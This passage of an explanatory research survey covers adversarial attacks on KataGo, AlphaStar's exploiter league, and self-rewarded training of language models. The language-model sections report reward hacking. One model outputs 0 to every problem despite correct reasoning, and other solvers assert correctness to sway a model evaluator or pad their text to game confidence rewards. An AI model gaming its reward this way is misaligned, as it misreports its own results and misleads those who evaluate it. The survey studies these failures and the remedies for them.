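People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, each with 100,000 visits per move, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server. He even won after giving that bot nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. His wins show that the attack does not depend on unlimited access to KataGo's network. The trained adversary did less well against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games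 against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Three attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games with rings already on the board. Soon afterward, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

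Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large groups.

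They trained new adversaries against each repaired program. The table gives the highest win rate they report at each search depth, and the figures in some rows come from more than one adversary.

| Repair | 512 visits (%) | 4,096 visits (%) | 65,536 visits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, network of December 2023 | 91 | 65 | 27 |
| Extra positions, network of May 2024 | – | 75 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 91 | 59 | 42 |
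| Vision transformer | – | – | 78 |

The higher figures for May 2024 came from a different adversary, so they do not mean that further training made KataGo weaker. Any adversary's results are only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

In the nine rounds, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. The next adversary then found a different kind of ring, though a human would see only slight differences and find the new ring no harder to defend against. The repair gave some protection: an adversary that had not played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repair also appears to have weakened ordinary play, because the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the repaired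 one when both used 4,096 visits.

One new adversary, which did not use rings, induced the December 2023 network to give away two stones as if it could then capture one back. The recapture was illegal because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions for such positions were the same whichever version of the rule was in force. The same shape is harmless in most games, so training had put little pressure on the network to account for the rule. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much less effective against deeper search.

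The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutional networks alone cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, though they do not rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. Their transformer reached about the level of top human players, but they trained it for only 563 GPU-days, about a fifth of what its adversary took in total. A larger or better-trained transformer might do better.

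Defending against one known attack took little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to withstand them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or for networks that learn more from each example. A novice can learn to avoid every kind of ring from a short explanation, whereas KataGo had trained on many kinds and still lost to new ones.

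### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

According to the KataGo training site, the project began moving self-play to transformer networks in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness. But the newest official network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not apply to the 2026 networks. The site's ratings do not show whether the weakness remains, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, and a weakness that all of them share would not affect the ranking.

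KataGo remains stronger than any human in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He had studied the program for months and said afterwards that he could not be sure of beating it consistently even with two stones. Before the match, he said that winning an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won. The bot was an older version, but the contrast shows that a program's strength in ordinary games is a poor guide to how exploitable it is.

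### A league with members that look for weaknesses

Researchers attacked KataGo after its training, whereas AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, faced attackers during training. StarCraft players command armies in real time, choose among three species and see only part of the map. AlphaStar first learned from records of human games. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes the next stage, in which AlphaStar trained in a league of agents with three roles.

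| Role | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all members of the league | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | Current and earlier main agents | To find the main agents' weaknesses |
| League exploiter | All members of the league | To find weaknesses that the league shares |

Much like Wang and colleagues' adversary, a main exploiter looks for a best response to one agent and need not play well against anyone else. Once it wins often enough, or has trained for a set time, a frozen copy joins the league, and the main agent has to learn to beat it. The exploiter then returns to the version that had learned only from human games and looks for another weakness. The designers want a strong all-round player, and they deliberately give the exploiters a different objective because training against them helps the main agent become one.

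The league also uses win rates to choose opponents, so an agent plays more often against those that still beat it, whereas fictitious play gives every past version the same weight. If an agent beats one old version 99% of the time and another 40% of the time, it can learn more from playing the second. The Capture the Flag population also provided varied opponents, but none of its members was assigned to exploit another.

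AlphaStar's main agents reached grandmaster, the top rank among human players, and Zhang and colleagues report that the program defeated professionals. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, says that self-play alone had not been enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft. The rank does not show how much of the improvement came from the exploiters, since AlphaStar also learned from human games. It also does not measure exploitability, because opponents on a public ladder do not train against a frozen copy of the agent for thousands of GPU-days.

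Exploiters appear to have kept finding weaknesses in AlphaStar's main agent. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller-scale study of the same method, observes that the exploiters could rival the main agent within a single training period, even though they had restarted from imitation and the main agent had never restarted. The method also needs so much computing power that one such period would have taken more than ten days with the smaller project's resources.

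Plain self-play can still produce an agent that beats the best human players, even in a game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for another real-time strategy game, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18 and led the public ranking in all ten weeks of a two-month trial. The agent may still be exploitable, since KataGo's record against humans was at least as good before anyone trained an adversary against it.

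Wang and colleagues also point to methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium. Programs using one of them, counterfactual regret minimisation, have beaten professional poker players, but the method is hard to apply to games with very many positions. Related methods have worked for the board game Stratego, whose tree of possible games is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's.

But an unexploitable strategy is not always the most profitable. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while paper wins every round. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent to exploit such mistakes. The agent trains against a league of strong agents, deliberately flawed players and its own past versions. The training assumes that flawed opponents do not adapt. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who plays rock ten times and then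 switches to scissors would violate that assumption and beat an agent that had settled on paper.

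## Language models trained without an answer key

Several methods train a language model on problems without an answer key by letting the model supply its own reward. Researchers want to train on these problems because correct answers are expensive to collect and may not exist for the hardest questions. The designers want correct answers, but the reward measures only how well the model's answers agree or how confident the model is in them. Nothing outside the model checks the answers, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner even when both players have the same blind spots. TTT-Discover also trained on open problems, but a separate program scored its attempts, and El and Zou's simulated audience was at least a different model from the one being trained.

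### Majority vote as a reward

The best-known method rewards answers that agree with the majority. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe one version, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, and a similar method called TTRL appeared at about the same time. One training step of SRT works as follows:

1. The system draws 16 problems.
2. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, with some randomness, so the final answers can differ.
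3. The system takes the commonest final answer to each problem as the correct one.
4. Every solution with that answer earns 1, and every other solution earns 0.
5. A policy gradient update makes the rewarded solutions more probable.

The method relies on the well-established finding that, across many problems, a model's most common answer to each is right more often than a single answer. This is probably because mistakes lead to many different numbers, while correct solutions all lead to the same one.

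### Why the commonest answer takes over

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a problem. As long as that answer stays the most common, the expected reward is $p$, so training raises $p$.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate how far one update could go. Training often includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model's current behaviour. The policy that does best under this penalty has

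$$p_{new} = \frac{p \, e^{1/\beta}}{p \, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, regardless of whether the answer is right. A real gradient step moves the odds in the same direction, but not as far. A theorem by He and colleagues shows that $p$ approaches 1 if the most common answer never changes and every update raises its probability.

Two hypothetical problems illustrate the result. In problem A, the model gives the right answer in 50% of its attempts, one wrong answer in 30%, and other wrong answers in 20%. In problem B, it gives one wrong answer in 50% of its attempts and the right answer in 30%. Suppose each update doubles the odds of the most common answer.

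| Updates | Commonest answer: right in A, wrong in B (%) | Runner-up: wrong in A, right in B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 97.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 0.06 |

Average accuracy can rise a lot even if training never corrects a wrong majority. If 70 of 100 problems are like A and 30 are like B, a single attempt is right 44% of the time before training and 70% after. But a vote among the untrained model's answers would already have been right on 70 of the problems.

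He et al. observed this when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence in the whole solution instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it had favoured at the start, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### One answer for every problem

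The formula treats each problem separately, but a single network answers them all. If the network gives the same answer to every problem, its attempts always agree and it earns the full reward. Learning to do this may be easier than learning mathematics. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned of this in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, giving the example of a model that answers 0 to every maths problem.

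Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on contest problems from outside them. On two of the collections, MATH and older problems from the US school contest AIME, training with majority vote did about as well as training with true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers finally reached. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

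Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of the same failure in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by majority vote, and the model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. They show two of its solutions from step 846. In one, about preparing a sugar solution of a given strength, the reasoning correctly arrives at 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, about the maximum speed of a wheel, the reasoning contains the correct formula. Both solutions then give 0 as the final answer and earn the full reward, because every other attempt also gave 0. Rahman and colleagues report that the model gave this answer to every problem. It could evidently still solve both questions, but training had taught it not to report the results.

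Of the models tested, only the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with majority vote, on both maths and science. This fits the formula, since strengthening a model's majority answers helps only if those answers are usually correct.

Better settings delay the collapse but do not seem to prevent it. He et al. compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DAPO problems, and tuned four settings for each reward. Performance eventually fell with nearly every combination, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The type of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made solutions too short, because every added word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led the model to pad its solutions with repetition, since repeated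 words are easy to predict.

Training can also stall without collapsing. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same AIME 2024 problems. Training on majority-vote answers raised its accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%. Agreement among the answers soon reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The same model reached 62.7% when trained on the true answers, but this is an upper bound rather than a fair target because those were also the test answers.

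### A model that marks its own work

A majority vote works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same. For essays or explanations, a language model can judge the work instead. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They showed an evaluator the problem and the solution, asked "Is the answer correct?" and used its probability of replying "Yes" as the reward:

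$$r = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem, solution, question})$$

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base both wrote and judged the solutions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when trained with true answers.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training far beyond this point. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. Solutions became formulaic and less and less related to the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others asserted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The evaluator tended to agree with such assertions.

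Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother but did not stop the collapse, because the solver found phrases that most of the models accepted. Adding the correct answers to the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

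The solver could not distinguish the problems that had this check, so it could not use its tricks only on the others. The logarithm in the reward probably helped too, because it heavily penalizes a confident "No". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty assertion raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 when the evaluator does not have the answer, but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.0001 when it does. The trick then gains about 0.095 in reward on each unchecked problem and loses about 9.1 on each checked one. Over 100 problems with ten checks, it gains 8.6 and loses 91. With one check, it gains 9.4 and loses 9.1, so the two nearly cancel.

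The experiment used school problems that the model could learn to solve almost perfectly. It does not show that 1% would be enough for harder problems, or for essays, which may have no single correct answer to give the evaluator.

### Why wrong votes can still help

TTRL raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard test, from 66.4% to 85.2%, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out. Training could not have done this if it only made the answers to each problem more concentrated. Wilson, Huang and Huang attribute the gain to each update adding up the gradients from a whole batch of problems. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, but wrong labels do damage when many of them push the weights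 in the same direction.

Suppose a batch has $B$ problems and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have a wrong majority. Let $R$ be the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update that true answers would give. Then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon \, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ is the typical size of the error that a wrong label causes, and $\rho_e$ measures how much those errors point in the same direction, where 0 means they are unrelated. The symbols $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ are the same quantities for the gradients under true answers, which share a direction.

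For example, suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, a value Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 0.21 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as closely aligned as the true gradients, $R$ is 0.35 for the smaller batch and still 0.30 for the larger one.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same solutions. The table below covers the smallest model. A value of 1 means that the expected update points in the same direction as it would with true answers, though sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

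| Reward | Solutions with the wrong reward (%) | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| True answers, some rewards reversed at random | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| True answers, some rewards reversed by length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| True answers, more rewards reversed by length | 31.4 | −0.129 |

The length rule marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. It reversed as many rewards as the random version in the 20.4% case, but it turned the update far from the true direction. For majority vote, the agreement was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

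The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote for 20 steps. At the start, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. By the end, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. These problems were not in the training data, so the improvement must have come from training on others. Training on true answers still worked better, raising majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes.

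These findings are consistent with the collapses, which took hundreds of steps. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so a large batch does not average the error out. Even over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail where a misconception affects many problems, or where training returns to the same problems until the errors accumulate. Early in training, a capable model's votes resemble true answers with some random mistakes, but this may not hold over a long run.

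### Ways to delay or prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers and measured accuracy on them during training. The best stopping point on this small set was also close to the best one for the other tests. The true answers supply the outer objective that the method otherwise lacks, but they are used only to choose when to stop.

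They also took the votes once, from the untrained model, and kept those labels fixed so that they could not follow the model towards a universal answer. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, however, fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the update that true answers would give. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but somewhat slower.

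Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues used only the third of the DAPO problems on which the largest share of sampled answers agreed, a selection that requires no answer key, and the model kept improving over several passes. They suspect that on hard problems, learning to give consistent answers is easier for a model than learning the mathematics.

Very small collections of problems appear to prevent collapse for another reason. A model trained with SRT on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not collapse. Once all 32 attempts at a problem agree, every reward equals the average and the gradient is zero. Learning therefore soon stops on a small collection, while a large one still has problems on which the model's attempts differ.

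Training before reinforcement learning can matter more than the reward. Rahman and colleagues took a small Llama model that had failed with majority vote and trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems. Majority vote then improved its results on unseen tests. There was no such gain when they trained the model on the final solutions without the reasoning.

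Other researchers have tried to make the vote harder to exploit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Co-Rewarding, which also checks agreement across related questions, and TTRL-Guard, which is meant to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. The survey cautions that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues reward solutions whose intermediate steps already favour their own final answer over the other answers the model gave. That might penalise an early solution that works towards 68.4 grams and then gives 0 as its answer. But once every attempt gives 0, there is no other answer to compare it with.

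### Models that set their own problems

The methods described so far use problems that people wrote. In proposer-solver self-play, a model acting as the proposer writes the problems, and a model acting as the solver tries to solve them. Both roles can start from the same model. The designers want problems the solver can learn from, but no formula measures that directly.

R-Zero, published in 2025, trains the solver by majority vote. He and colleagues explain that it rewards the proposer most when the solver is about 50% sure of its answer, with a penalty for repetition. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of the solver's attempts that give the commonest answer, a simple reward of this kind is

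$$r_{proposer} = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The proposer gets a reward of 1 if five of ten attempts at its problem agree, 0.2 if nine agree, and 0 if all ten agree. This discourages trivial problems, but it also steers the proposer toward problems whose majority answer is least reliable. An ambiguous question with no right answer might split the attempts as evenly as a good one.

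Absolute Zero, also from 2025, avoids both difficulties by using only code. The proposer writes programming problems of suitable difficulty, and a computer runs the code to get the correct result. The solver is rewarded for matching that result, so the majority vote among its own answers doesn't affect the grading.

Running the code therefore keeps invalid problems out of the training set and supplies true answers for the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies these two functions separately. The solver had to predict what a short program would print, either in Python or in a small artificial language with 15 operators. For each language, the researchers compared seven combinations of filter, proposer reward and solver reward. Without the filter, training collapsed irreversibly whatever the rewards were. This also happened in the artificial language, so peculiarities of Python cannot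 be the cause.

Without the filter, giving the proposer access to true answers made the collapse faster if the solver's reward came from the model itself. This may be because such a proposer can find problems the solver gets wrong, and the solver then learns its own wrong answers as if they were correct. Rentschler and Roberts stabilised training with a few true answers, but people had written all the problems in their experiment. True answers may help much less when the problems are faulty.

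A proposer's problems can also become less varied. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, moving back towards the untrained model's performance. The proposer still varies the wording, but the problems increasingly require the same few skills. Problems about trains, taps and bank accounts may all lead to the same equation, and a repetition penalty that compares wording would not detect this. The R-Diverse method compares problems by the reasoning skills they require, and its results kept improving for five rounds. However, the comparison comes from R-Diverse's own developers, and five rounds is a short run.

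Later systems change who judges or how the proposer is rewarded. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, mentions Agent0, which extends the two roles to tasks that require tools, and populations whose subgroups evaluate one another instead of themselves. It also warns that long conversations between language models drift towards the same few themes whatever the starting topic, which would make the problems less varied. Another system, CPMobius, rewards the proposer according to how the solver's performance changes. This reward is closer to the designers' goal than a reward for difficulty, but it requires a trustworthy measure of performance.

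He and colleagues expect more from external checks, such as compilers and proof checkers, because these do not become less reliable as the model improves. In their early tests, rewards based on checking solutions led to sustained improvement without the usual collapse. But evaluation code can have errors, as the AI CUDA Engineer's faulty scorer showed. Even a perfect proof checker can confirm only that the solver has proved a theorem, so training the proposer requires a separate measure of whether the theorem was a useful exercise.
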